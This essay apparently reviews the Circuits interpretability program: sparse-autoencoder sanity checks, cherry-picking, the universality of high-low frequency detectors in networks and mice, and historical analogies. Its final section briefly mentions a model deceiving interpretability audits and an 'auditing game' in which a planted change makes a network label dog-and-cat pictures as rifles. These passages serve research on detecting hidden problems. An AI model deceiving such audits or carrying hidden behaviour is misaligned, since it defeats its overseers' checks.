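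In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made autoencoders partly random by fixing either the directions of their features or the pattern of when those features are active. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and their features worked about as well for changing a model's behavior. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

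These results weaken any argument that a feature must be real because an autoencoder found it and people can describe it. Gorton's additional curve detectors have better support, because the test with drawn curves was independent of the autoencoder's training.

Other researchers have returned to Casper's complaint about multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) alludes to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett, Miller and Wolford reported apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. They wanted to show that testing thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests can produce false positives.

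*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a correction called knockoffs, which gives each feature a fake partner with similar statistical properties but no additional information about the task. A feature counts as a discovery only if it beats its partner by a wide enough margin, and the number of fakes that beat their real partners by the same margin provides an estimate of how many discoveries are false. In one analysis, the researchers selected 129 features and expected at most 10 percent of them, or about 13, to be false discoveries. The correction tests only whether a feature is related to the task, not whether the feature's label or the circuit drawn around it is correct.

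*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists cherry-picking as a concern, because many findings rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgments. It recommends applying statistical corrections when screening thousands of neurons, and measuring how much of a model's behavior a proposed circuit explains. Researchers have begun to apply formal tests to circuits in language models, but usually to circuits that someone has already chosen to publish.

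Readers cannot easily detect that choice afterward. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that describe how an input would have to change for a model to make a different decision. It found that selective reporting can look just like ordinary variation, even when the stated procedure is reproducible. It recommends setting rules in advance for how researchers generate and report explanations. For circuits, the equivalent would be for researchers to draw the neurons at random before looking at them and report every failure.

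Cammarata's random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL partly addresses the concern about cherry-picking, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points. But the sample consists of neuron labels, and explaining a random sample of circuits as thoroughly as the curve detectors would take far longer.

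## Do the same features appear in other networks and in brains?

A case study of one network is worth more if its findings hold for other networks. *Zoom In* claims that they do; this is its third claim, universality. The best test so far involves high-low frequency detectors. The Circuits group found them unexpectedly, looked for them in other networks, and suggested that they might also exist in animals. In February 2026, neuroscientists reported something similar in mice.

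### Why universality mattered

Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could continue even if universality turned out to be false. Researchers could still understand the circuits in InceptionV1, but their explanations might not apply to any other network. They would then have to concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these "stop changing every year". If universality holds, researchers can recognize a feature they already understand when it appears in a new model. That would save a lot of labor, since explaining ten curve detectors took months of work.

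Their argument began with the almost universally accepted point that vision networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be very surprising for different networks to form the same ones and connect them in the same ways.

Earlier research had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not consider this decisive. Detectors for different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would fire for many of the same photographs. The group therefore described a stricter test, in which researchers would first characterize several features and show that those exact features form in many models. They would then find matching features over several layers of different models and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

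In 2020, Olah and colleagues had only "anecdotal" evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, two versions of Inception and some residual networks, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They suspected that universality was true, but they did not know whether these features were typical.

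### A feature nobody was looking for

Spatial frequency describes how finely a pattern varies across an image. Fur and wire mesh have a high spatial frequency, while a smooth wall or a blurred background has a low one. High-low frequency detectors respond to a high frequency on one side and a low one on the other. The group found fifteen of them while systematically going through the early layers. They are in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, and make up about 6 percent of its 256 neurons.

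The photographs that most activated one of the detectors often showed a textured object in front of a blurry background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also fired where brushed metal met the shiny screen of a music player, and in response to the text of a watermark. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* therefore distinguishes these neurons from boundary detectors, because frequency can also change where there is no object boundary.

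Even so, the next layer mostly uses these neurons as evidence of a boundary. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the family, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. These later neurons often ignore which side has more detail.

The researchers also drew artificial patterns, varying their orientation and the difference in frequency between the two sides. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

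### Two groups of neurons, arranged side by side

A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could line up earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. Or it could take neurons that have no preferred direction and give them different weights on each side.

The weights in InceptionV1 fit the second method. Most of the strong connections into a detector come from two groups of neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. If a detector responds to detail on the left, the fine-texture group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the coarse-texture group has the reverse. All fifteen detectors get input from the same two groups and differ only in the spatial arrangement of the weights, which sets each detector's orientation.

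The researchers had first noticed the two groups by eye. To check that the groups were real, they used matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simpler lists. For one detector, let w(c, p) be the weight from earlier neuron c at position p. The method looks for an approximation of the form

w(c, p) ≈ h(c) × H(p) + l(c) × L(p).

The nonnegative numbers h(c) and l(c) measure how strongly neuron c belongs to each of two groups. H(p) and L(p) are maps of the patch, with positive values where the corresponding group excites the detector and negative values where it inhibits the detector. Each detector has its own maps, but all detectors share h and l. The method does not specify which neurons belong together or what they should respond to.

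Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fine-texture neuron has h = 0.9 and l = 0, and a coarse-texture neuron has h = 0 and l = 0.4. H is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and L is the opposite. If the fine-texture neuron's activation is 2 on the left and the coarse-texture neuron's is 2 on the right, the total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, and the detector fires. If the picture is flipped, the total is −2.6, which the network replaces with zero. If both sides have fine detail, the contributions cancel out.

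Feature visualizations showed a generic fine texture for one group and a generic coarse texture for the other. When the researchers tested the groups on drawn patterns, each responded to the expected range of frequencies and mostly ignored orientation. The two groups' maps were close to mirror images of each other.

The fit was not perfect, because one earlier neuron already responded to texture contrasts in a particular direction, though it seemed to contribute mainly as another source of fine detail. A narrow step between these two layers, like the one before the curve detectors, may also make the two groups stand out more clearly.

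### Counterparts in other networks

The group found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each detector was a single neuron, so the group didn't have to combine several to get a match. These detectors and the ones in InceptionV1 were all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through their networks, measured as the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

This range is less precise than it sounds. AlexNet has so few layers that its figure would change by more than ten percentage points if the detectors were one layer earlier or later. Still, the detectors appeared early in every case, which makes sense if they are one of the simpler steps toward finding objects.

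The group also found a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, so the detectors probably do not depend on ImageNet's many pictures of animals. But both datasets consist of photographs, and a camera focused on its subject often blurs the background. The researchers accepted that an artificial dataset might produce no such detectors. Networks may share this feature largely because people train them on similar pictures, in which case a network trained on medical scans, for example, might not have it.

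The evidence about wiring is more unusual. The researchers applied matrix factorization to the detectors in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50. In each network, it again produced one fine-texture group and one coarse-texture group, with nearly symmetric maps. The same groups appeared in networks without InceptionV1's narrow step, so that step cannot be the whole explanation. A network could have built the detectors another way, so finding the same construction each time shows a similarity beyond the shared feature.

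This partly meets the second step of the test that Olah and colleagues set. But it covers only the connections into one family of neurons, while the test required matching features over several layers. The comparison also relies on pictures of neurons and weights, with no numerical threshold for what counts as a match.

### Two-part neurons in mice

*Zoom In* also suggested that artificial networks might be used to predict features still unknown to biologists. Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors could not count as such a prediction, because biologists had already found them in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested to the group that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

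Almost six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, described neurons with a similar layout. They studied the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, using a procedure called an inception loop:

1. They showed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
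2. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after correction for noise.
3. They used these models to create the image that should excite a neuron most, along with 20 other images. These had to differ from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85 percent of the maximum predicted response.
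4. They showed the images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

The differences among the 20 images show which changes have little effect on a neuron's response. For many neurons, the images varied mainly in one part of the neuron's patch of the visual field, where a texture could shift without weakening the response much. A strong response required a fixed pattern in the other part. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance.

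In tests on 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best single image, fairly close to the predicted 85 percent. The researchers then built images with a fixed pattern on one side and random pieces of a texture on the other. These were 86 percent as effective as the original varied images, whereas images filled entirely with texture were only 31 percent as effective. Both parts of the patch mattered, since blanking out the fixed part of the best image left 74 percent of the response and blanking out the texture left only 33 percent.

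Experiments in living animals therefore give good support to the two-part structure. In most of the mice, the researchers chose neurons that tolerated a lot of variation, but neurons picked at random gave similar results.

The evidence about spatial frequency depends more on the models. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77 percent preferred finer patterns in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with striped patterns. The models predicted that 99.1 percent of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2 percent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 percent, and in both for 38.3 percent.

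These are predictions, and nobody recorded mouse neurons responding to the striped birds. The modeling procedure could itself create a preference for boundaries, so the researchers tested it on simulated versions of two classic types of visual neuron. Most of these, 83.3 percent of one type and 75 percent of the other, preferred a single striped pattern with no boundary, so the procedure does not automatically produce a preference for boundaries.

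### How close is the match?

The published paper discusses artificial detectors only briefly, near the end. Ding and colleagues wrote that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and that it may be a common feature that biological and artificial vision use to find boundaries. Andreas Tolias, a co-author, said in a University of Göttingen press release that differences in texture or spatial frequency are the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background. The detectors in InceptionV1 seem to serve much the same purpose.

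The artificial and mouse neurons are less alike in what they respond to. The two groups that feed the artificial detectors respond to fine or coarse textures in general, but the mouse neurons are more selective. A mouse neuron's response fell to 74 percent when the researchers replaced its preferred texture with another neuron's, and to 55 percent when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of natural images.

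Frequency alone also predicts little about how strongly a mouse neuron responds. Ding and colleagues inserted thousands of natural image pieces into each part of the patch and compared their frequencies with the predicted responses. The typical correlation was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the texture part. The signs are as expected, but squaring the correlations shows that frequency accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in predicted responses for the fixed part and 1 percent for the texture part. The pieces differed in many other ways, which would weaken any correlation, but a neuron that mainly detected differences in frequency would probably have shown stronger correlations than these.

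The proportions also differ. High-low frequency detectors are a small, specialized family in InceptionV1, whereas most of the sampled mouse neurons shared the bias toward finer patterns on one side. The mouse result looks more like a widespread tendency than a matching family of neurons.

The study provides even less evidence about whether the wiring matches. Ding and colleagues used a separate dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's neurons with a detailed map of their connections. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them signals. This would fit a visual system that assembles complex detectors from simpler ones. But the researchers did not trace connections from a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group into a two-part neuron, as the Circuits team had done in InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues expect more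 complete maps to allow finer tests of how a neuron's inputs jointly produce the two-part structure.

### Did the earlier work guide the search?

A conference abstract for an earlier version of the mouse study, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2022), described neurons that tolerated shifts in only one part of their patch, but mentioned neither spatial frequency nor artificial detectors. The abstract of the first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), added boundaries defined by frequency but still did not compare the neurons with artificial detectors. The abstract of the April 2025 version included that comparison and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems, a stronger claim than the published paper makes.

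Sophia Sanborn connects the two projects. *Zoom In* thanks Sanborn for deep engagement with the possible links between the paper's work and neuroscience. Sanborn is also an author of the 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper, but not of the 2022 abstract or the 2023 preprint. The team had reported both the two-part structure and the frequency boundaries before Sanborn became an author. The earlier work on InceptionV1 therefore more likely influenced how the team interpreted its results than what it looked for, although some members may have known about the artificial detectors from the start.

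The method made no assumption about frequency, so the researchers did not find the pattern simply because they were testing for it. But nobody had specified in advance how similar a mouse neuron would have to be to count as a match, and it would be easy to find a loose resemblance afterward to one of the many features known from artificial networks. The Circuits group had at least named this feature in 2020, which makes coincidence a less convincing explanation.

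The prediction was also less risky than it might seem, because scientists already had reason to expect that some part of the brain uses differences in spatial frequency to tell an object from its background. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Klymenko and Weisstein on how people use this cue, often seeing the finer region as the object. The mouse study moderately supports the idea that artificial and biological vision arrive at similar features, but it is not the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

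### Shared features in newer vision models

High-low frequency detectors are simple features, and the first comparisons involved similar kinds of network. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah discussed a more different model, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into categories. He said that much of its low-level vision was very similar to that of earlier networks, but that it also contained many things that were "qualitatively different", including multimodal neurons, which respond to the same subject in different forms, such as a photograph and a written name. Researchers had previously seen such neurons only in humans, so in this case the biological discovery came first.

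Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared features in three newer models. DinoV2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with text, and a vision transformer from ImageNet's categories. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on all three. At each step, it converted the activity of one randomly chosen model into a short list of active features Z, and then tried to reconstruct the activity of every model from that list. Training minimized the total error

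‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖,

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the activities of the three models and each D translates the features back into the activity of one model.

The shared features ranged from colors and curves to animal haunches and the faces of crowds. Features shared by more models also tended to be more important. This extends the case for universality well beyond early vision, but the researchers also found features specific to DinoV2.

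The method favors shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct all three models reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. The results therefore show that many shared features exist, but they don't reliably show what proportion of each model's features are shared. A single entry in the list could also help to reconstruct two models that detect different things, such as fur in one and dogs in the other.

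Differences between lists of features are also hard to interpret. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If this is true, a mismatch between the features found in two networks may come from the autoencoders, so it is only weak evidence that the networks differ.

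Thasarathan and colleagues compared the models' final layers, and that comparison cannot show whether the models compute a shared feature in the same way. Networks that learn modular addition, for example, give the same answers whether they use the "clock" or the "pizza" method. The circuits for state capitals in Claude and Llama, however, are very similar. Someone who finds a familiar feature in a new network has a good first guess about how the network computes it, but still has to check the weights.

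## Does natural science advance through detailed case studies?

Some sciences began with detailed descriptions of a few things. That is a good reason to allow such work in a young field, but a weaker reason to trust any particular description. The circuits researchers also chose only historical examples that had succeeded, and they understated how much measurement mattered in some of them.

### A field without agreed standards

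*Zoom In* borrows an account of scientific progress from the historian Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that researchers in a field share. Researchers doing "normal science" use a paradigm to solve puzzles, while those doing "extraordinary science" lack a settled one, because nobody has established one or because a crisis has weakened it. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability had no paradigm yet, since researchers disagreed even about what to study and how.

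They therefore distrusted tests borrowed from neighboring fields. A method that highlights the dog in every photograph of a dog could score well on a benchmark and please users, even if the network had actually relied on the grass. A later forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes a related complaint about practical tests. Interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with simpler methods that ignore a network's insides, so the research that survives is whatever performs best on those tests, which may not be what produced understanding.

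But benchmarks also expose bad ideas quickly, so a field without them needs another way to catch mistakes. The group instead made small claims that an edit to the weights could refute. For example, *Zoom In* describes a circuit in InceptionV1 that recognizes dogs' heads. Over three layers, the circuit keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to heads facing either way. If this account is right, setting the inhibiting weights to zero should make the detectors for left-facing heads respond more strongly to right-facing ones. For a small enough circuit, a researcher can work out the effect of an edit mathematically.

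A testable claim is still weaker than one that has survived a test. In the 2020 essay, editing the weights of the dog circuit was only a plan for a future article.

Kuhn also offers the defense only partial support. As *mech interp lacks good paradigms* points out, he thought research without a paradigm was little more than gathering facts at random. His account may explain why a new field lacks good measures, but it does not imply that case studies will supply them. The same essay describes a hypothetical researcher who studies a component that becomes more active both when a system warms up and when two gases mix, and who concludes that it must be polysemantic. Someone who knew about entropy, a measure of disorder that rises in both cases, would see a single quantity. If Cammarata's later view is correct, the neuron for cats and cars is a real example, because it detects a V-shaped outline.

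### When to trust a number

In 2024, Olah and Jermyn argued that researchers in a young field should be wary of summary statistics, which reduce rich data to a single number. They cited Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the same averages, spread and correlation but look different when plotted. The first is scattered loosely around a line, the second follows a smooth curve, the third is a straight line except for one point, and the fourth is a vertical line except for one point.

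The same thing can happen with neurons. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 for every image, and another has an activation of 10 for one image in 100 and 0 for the rest. Both average 0.1, but only the second looks like a detector.

A single number works best when researchers already know which explanations to compare, such as two theories of gravity that predict different gravitational waves. It helps much less when nobody has thought of the right explanation. Olah and Jermyn give the example of a physicist in the 1800s who was trying to explain the Sun's energy and could not have considered nuclear physics.

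They also described a mistake by their own team. While training sparse autoencoders, the team replaced the usual penalty on the strength of features with one based on tanh, a function that levels off, so that a very strong feature is penalized hardly more than a fairly strong one. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team realized that the statistics were misleading only when they examined the features themselves.

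Looking at features can also mislead researchers, since people found patterns even in random combinations of BERT's neurons. Olah and Jermyn conceded that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Leavitt and Morcos drew nearly the opposite lesson from the complexity of neural networks. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they warned that intuitions about simple systems can fail badly in complex ones. For example, most of a one-dimensional bell curve lies near its center, but in n dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical point lies about √n from the center. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly all the points are about 100 away, in a shell only a few units thick, which Leavitt and Morcos compared to a soap bubble. A layer of a network can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an explanation that feels obvious may still be wrong.

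They also wanted predictions to be precise and quantified. They rated "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function as a very weak hypothesis, because "foundation" is too vague for any experiment to refute the claim. The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, has much the same problem. But Olah's group said its claims were partly advice on how to think about networks, and advice can be useful without being falsifiable.

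Leavitt and Morcos also gave an example of a striking neuron that mattered less than it seemed to. Radford and colleagues had found a language model neuron that tracked whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest later removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Leavitt and Morcos called intuition essential and accepted that not every method can be quantified, and Olah and Jermyn supported measurement where appropriate. Measuring the effect of a particular edit should satisfy both sides, because the researchers know exactly what the number means.

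### What Hooke saw

In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke described the "pores, or cells" in cork, which he thought were perhaps the first anyone had ever seen (Hektoen International, 2023).

Hooke discovered real cells but did not know what they were. *Why did Robert Hooke call them “cells”?* explains that he saw empty compartments because cork cells are dead at maturity. The name was an architectural metaphor for their appearance, not part of a theory of life. Schwann's cell theory came 174 years after *Micrographia*. Hooke's work is therefore a better precedent for discovering that something exists than for understanding it.

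The claim that the microscope languished for about fifty years before Hooke is only roughly right. Francesco Stelluti published detailed drawings of bees in 1625, and Marcello Malpighi described the capillaries in frogs' lungs in 1661. Hooke's *Micrographia* was also not a lasting turning point. In the early 1690s, Hooke complained that Antony van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered bacteria, was almost the only serious user of microscopes left.

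Close observation also contributed to Schwann's worst mistake, a false claim about how cells form that EBSCO traces to the botanist Matthias Schleiden. In 1838, Schleiden proposed that a nucleus forms around a smaller body, the nucleolus, and that the rest of the cell then forms around the nucleus, much as a crystal grows. He had relied heavily on endosperm, the tissue that feeds a plant embryo, and mistook it for a typical tissue, when in fact many nuclei can appear in it before any walls separate them.

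Better observations were already available when Schwann published his theory. According to *History of Biology*, Barthélemy Dumortier discovered cell division before Hugo von Mohl, who usually gets the credit. Both described it in the 1830s. The error and the evidence against it thus both came from case studies, and biologists needed examples from more than one kind of tissue to identify the error.

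### Spectral lines and the periodic table

A chemical element emits light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as bright lines in a spectrum. Scientists had measured these wavelengths precisely long before Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, according to a history of spectroscopy from MIT. They first tried to explain the lines as harmonics, like the overtones of a vibrating string, and failed. This history does not support Olah and Jermyn's claim that the discovery of the lines was qualitative and "only really became quantitative" when Bohr used them to understand the atom.

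In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula that fit the four visible lines of hydrogen. In angstroms, a unit equal to a tenth of a nanometer, the wavelength is

λ = 3,645 × m²/(m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Balmer's formula gives 6,561 for m = 3, and the measured value is 6,562. Balmer had no idea why the formula worked, according to the Linda Hall Library. Johannes Rydberg soon found a more general formula, and by 1890 he was checking whether its deviations were larger than the errors of observation, as Chemistry World recounts.

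These numbers helped Bohr develop the theory. In a 1962 interview with Kuhn and others, published by AIP as *Niels Bohr*, he recalled that he had learned from the known series of lines how an atom emits light as its electrons become more tightly bound. According to the magazine *Spectroscopy*, the formulas of Balmer and Rydberg then provided crucial confirmation of his theory.

Precise measurements can therefore be valuable decades before anyone understands them. The example is still consistent with Olah and Jermyn's warning about summary statistics, because Balmer worked with four separate wavelengths and would have learned nothing from their average, 4,966 angstroms.

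The Circuits group also compared its sorting of neurons into families to Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. Mendeleev arranged the elements long before anyone could explain their order. Bohr recalled realizing that an element's position in the table matched the number of electrons in its atom. But Mendeleev used measured atomic weights as well as chemical properties, and he predicted the properties of undiscovered elements. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875 and germanium in 1886, and both fit gaps in his table.

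The neuron families have no comparable success. The curve detectors also had gaps, and Gorton later found features that filled several of these gaps, but the group had not predicted them.

### The cases that history forgets

*Zoom In* lists cells, DNA, atoms and subatomic particles as examples of progress by looking more closely. This historical argument has a cherry-picking problem of its own, since all of these examples are famous because they worked. Suppose that 20 great discoveries began with close description, but that 2,000 other descriptive projects led nowhere. A new descriptive project would then have only about a 1 percent chance of leading to a great discovery. Nobody has counted the failures, so the real chance is unknown.

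Some of the failures were as detailed as the successes. From 1877, Giovanni Schiaparelli and other astronomers drew networks of straight lines on Mars. Percival Lowell made intricate maps of hundreds of them, which he took for canals. Better instruments later showed that the canals did not exist. Observers had unconsciously joined up faint, irregular markings at the limit of what they could see. Olah and Jermyn's argument that some patterns are too complex to be noise or artifacts has to allow for structure that comes from the observer.

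Selection bias also affects stories about unpopular research. Olah and colleagues suggested that new sciences should perhaps expect not to be taken seriously. Bohr recalled that Carl Runge, an expert on spectra, publicly regretted that Bohr's paper had contaminated the literature. But people also dismiss a great deal of work that deserves it, so early hostility is hardly evidence either way.

### When one organism can stand for many

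Biologists regularly learn about many species by studying one, often chosen for convenience. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied nerve impulses in squid because one of the squid's nerve fibers is thick enough to hold an electrode. In 1952 they published equations, based on their electrical measurements, that predicted an impulse speed of about 19 meters per second, compared with a measured speed of about 21.

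The squid fiber was not a random sample, and neither were the curve detectors. The squid fiber's basic mechanism also operates in human nerves because squid and humans inherited it from common ancestors. A case chosen for convenience can therefore support a general claim if there is reason to expect other cases to share its mechanism and someone then checks them.

Networks have no common ancestry in this sense, but similar designs, training data and training methods might make them alike. Olah and colleagues recognized that much depended on this similarity, and asked whether anyone would study cells in general if each species had cells with completely different proteins and internal parts. Evidence from other networks, and more loosely from mice, makes it reasonable to generalize about some simple visual features, but gives much less reason to generalize about whole circuits in deeper layers.

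### A mapped worm and a mapped chip

Even a complete map of a small system may not explain how the system works. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram in 1986. The diagram helped them understand small circuits, such as the one that makes the worm back away from a touch, but it was not enough to explain the worm's overall behavior. It shows which neurons connect, but not how a signal changes as it passes between them.

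Researchers who study artificial networks know every weight, so they do not face that obstacle. A computer chip is a closer comparison. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, and another team had already mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

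Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others were needed for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happened to matter for that game and not the others, but a researcher might mistakenly report finding a "Donkey Kong transistor".

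The other methods had similar problems. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none was directly involved in setting it. An algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections, but the chip has only one physical type. Matrix factorization, which the Circuits group used on its high-low frequency detectors, found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals were real but did not explain how the chip processes information.

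The study is a strong warning against explanations based only on ablation or on what a neuron responds to. It weakens the account of the curve detectors less, because the Circuits group also followed the computation through the weights. In that work, the group worked mostly like the engineer in a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, which Brown (2014) retells in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. The engineer tries to understand a radio by tracing its components and drawing a circuit diagram, while the biologist snips one transistor out of each of a hundred radios and records the noises they make.

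Jonas and Kording also discussed a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to describe it accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it. The hand-written curve detectors partly meet this standard, but they don't work well with color and texture.

An engineer tracing a chip, however, already knows what an adder is, and the Circuits group often lacked this kind of prior knowledge. Jonas and Kording thought a search for an adder might succeed if the researchers understood binary numbers well. A network may use a method that nobody has a concept for yet, and then even a perfect diagram could be hard to understand. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods first on systems whose workings are known, as interpretability researchers have since done with circuits they built into networks themselves.

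### Old standards for a new object

If interpretability already has a paradigm, researchers cannot excuse a lack of standards by saying the field is young. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of cognition using networks of simple units. The idea that networks represent things, and can spread a representation over many neurons, came from these fields, as did many of the methods. For example, interpretability researchers look for the images that most excite a neuron, which is essentially what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with animals in 1959.

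Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many researchers doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, so documenting some was a legitimate contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, although neuroscientists had observed similar neurons perhaps as early as 1998. The second wave relied on sparse autoencoders, and by 2025 it had serious problems too, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. On this account, a case study like that of the curve detectors was valuable for its time, but a similar one today would need to do more than show that structure exists.

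*Zoom In* gives Sharkey some support. It says that interpretability has no shared way to evaluate results, but that the paper's evidence for curve detectors seems to meet the standards of neuroscience. Sharkey thinks computational neuroscience has made limited progress on brains, so meeting its standards is not entirely reassuring. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* concedes that whether the field has a paradigm is partly subjective. Someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say that it has none. In the comments, Adam Shai suggested that people who say this may mean that the field has no good paradigm, and Sharkey was unsure whether the distinction should change what researchers do.

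Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science". It uses the methods of natural science to study artificial, mathematical objects. Physicists observe the world and look for equations that describe it, whereas interpretability researchers already have the equations and have to experiment to find out what they mean.

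Researchers who study neural networks have advantages that Hooke lacked. They can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and change any weight they like. A biologist would need to know every reaction in every cell to be in a similar position. These experiments are also easy to run, so a researcher can often immediately test an idea about how a circuit works, which weakens the case for relying on description alone.

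Even with perfect access, observations depend on the researcher's assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are rarely active and combine by addition. Whether an explanation is good also depends on its purpose, since a safety guarantee requires more precision than scientific curiosity does. They add that the project rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalize to new data. Case studies can make this conjecture more plausible but cannot establish it for all networks.

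The comparison with cells is weakest on how quickly the subject changes. Cork had the same kind of cells in Schwann's day as in Hooke's, so biologists could take 174 years to develop a theory without the early descriptions going out of date. InceptionV1 was already six years old when *Zoom In* appeared, and engineers had moved on to newer designs. A detailed description of one network can go out of date long before anyone develops a theory to explain it, unless the same circuits appear in the networks that replace it.

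## Did the practical payoff arrive?

By late 2026, Anthropic was using tools that read a language model's internal activity to investigate misbehavior and to monitor models in use. These tools have found problems that the models' words did not reveal. But most of the tools do not trace circuits, and only a long and disputed chain of work connects them to the curve detectors.

### The usefulness charge

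In their survey, Räuker and colleagues called on the whole field of interpretability to produce tools that help engineers. In 2023 Casper, a co-author of the survey, criticized mechanistic interpretability in particular. Casper thought the key purpose of such research was to find problems in AI systems, especially hidden ones, and objected that it had produced no competitive tools for doing so.

"Competitive" sets a high bar, because a tool that works can still be worse than a cheaper alternative. Casper wanted researchers to judge all methods on the same scale, by whether they helped people do at least one of three things:

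- predict how a system will handle new inputs
- control a system through well-chosen edits to its weights
- replace a system with a simpler, reverse-engineered one

Casper also objected to the dependence on expert labor. Casper thought mechanistic work could scale only if computers generated the hypotheses, and that AI safety researchers should put automating that step ahead of all other mechanistic work.

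One reader replied that full automation was too high a bar, and that it would be enough if human labor grew much more slowly than the network. Going from 10,000 neurons to 10 million would multiply the labor by 1,000 if it were proportional to the number of neurons, but only by 1.75 if it were proportional to the logarithm of that number.

Casper complained that exploratory research made up most of the field's work, but did not want it to stop. Casper also argued that researchers should always be able to explain how it might lead to something useful.

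### Promises with few dates

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described what Olah hoped to gain from looking inside networks. Olah called the description "pretty accurate" in a comment on the post. His main hope was that developers would audit a model before releasing it, and throw it out and try again if it had learned something dangerous. Hubinger noted that this would work only if the model was not actively deceiving the tools.

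Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game" to evaluate its progress. One researcher changed a network, for example by making it label pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Daniel Filan later reviewed a post about the game and asked how well the auditors had done since it was written. He also doubted that the Circuits group's method of inspecting weights and neurons by hand would scale.

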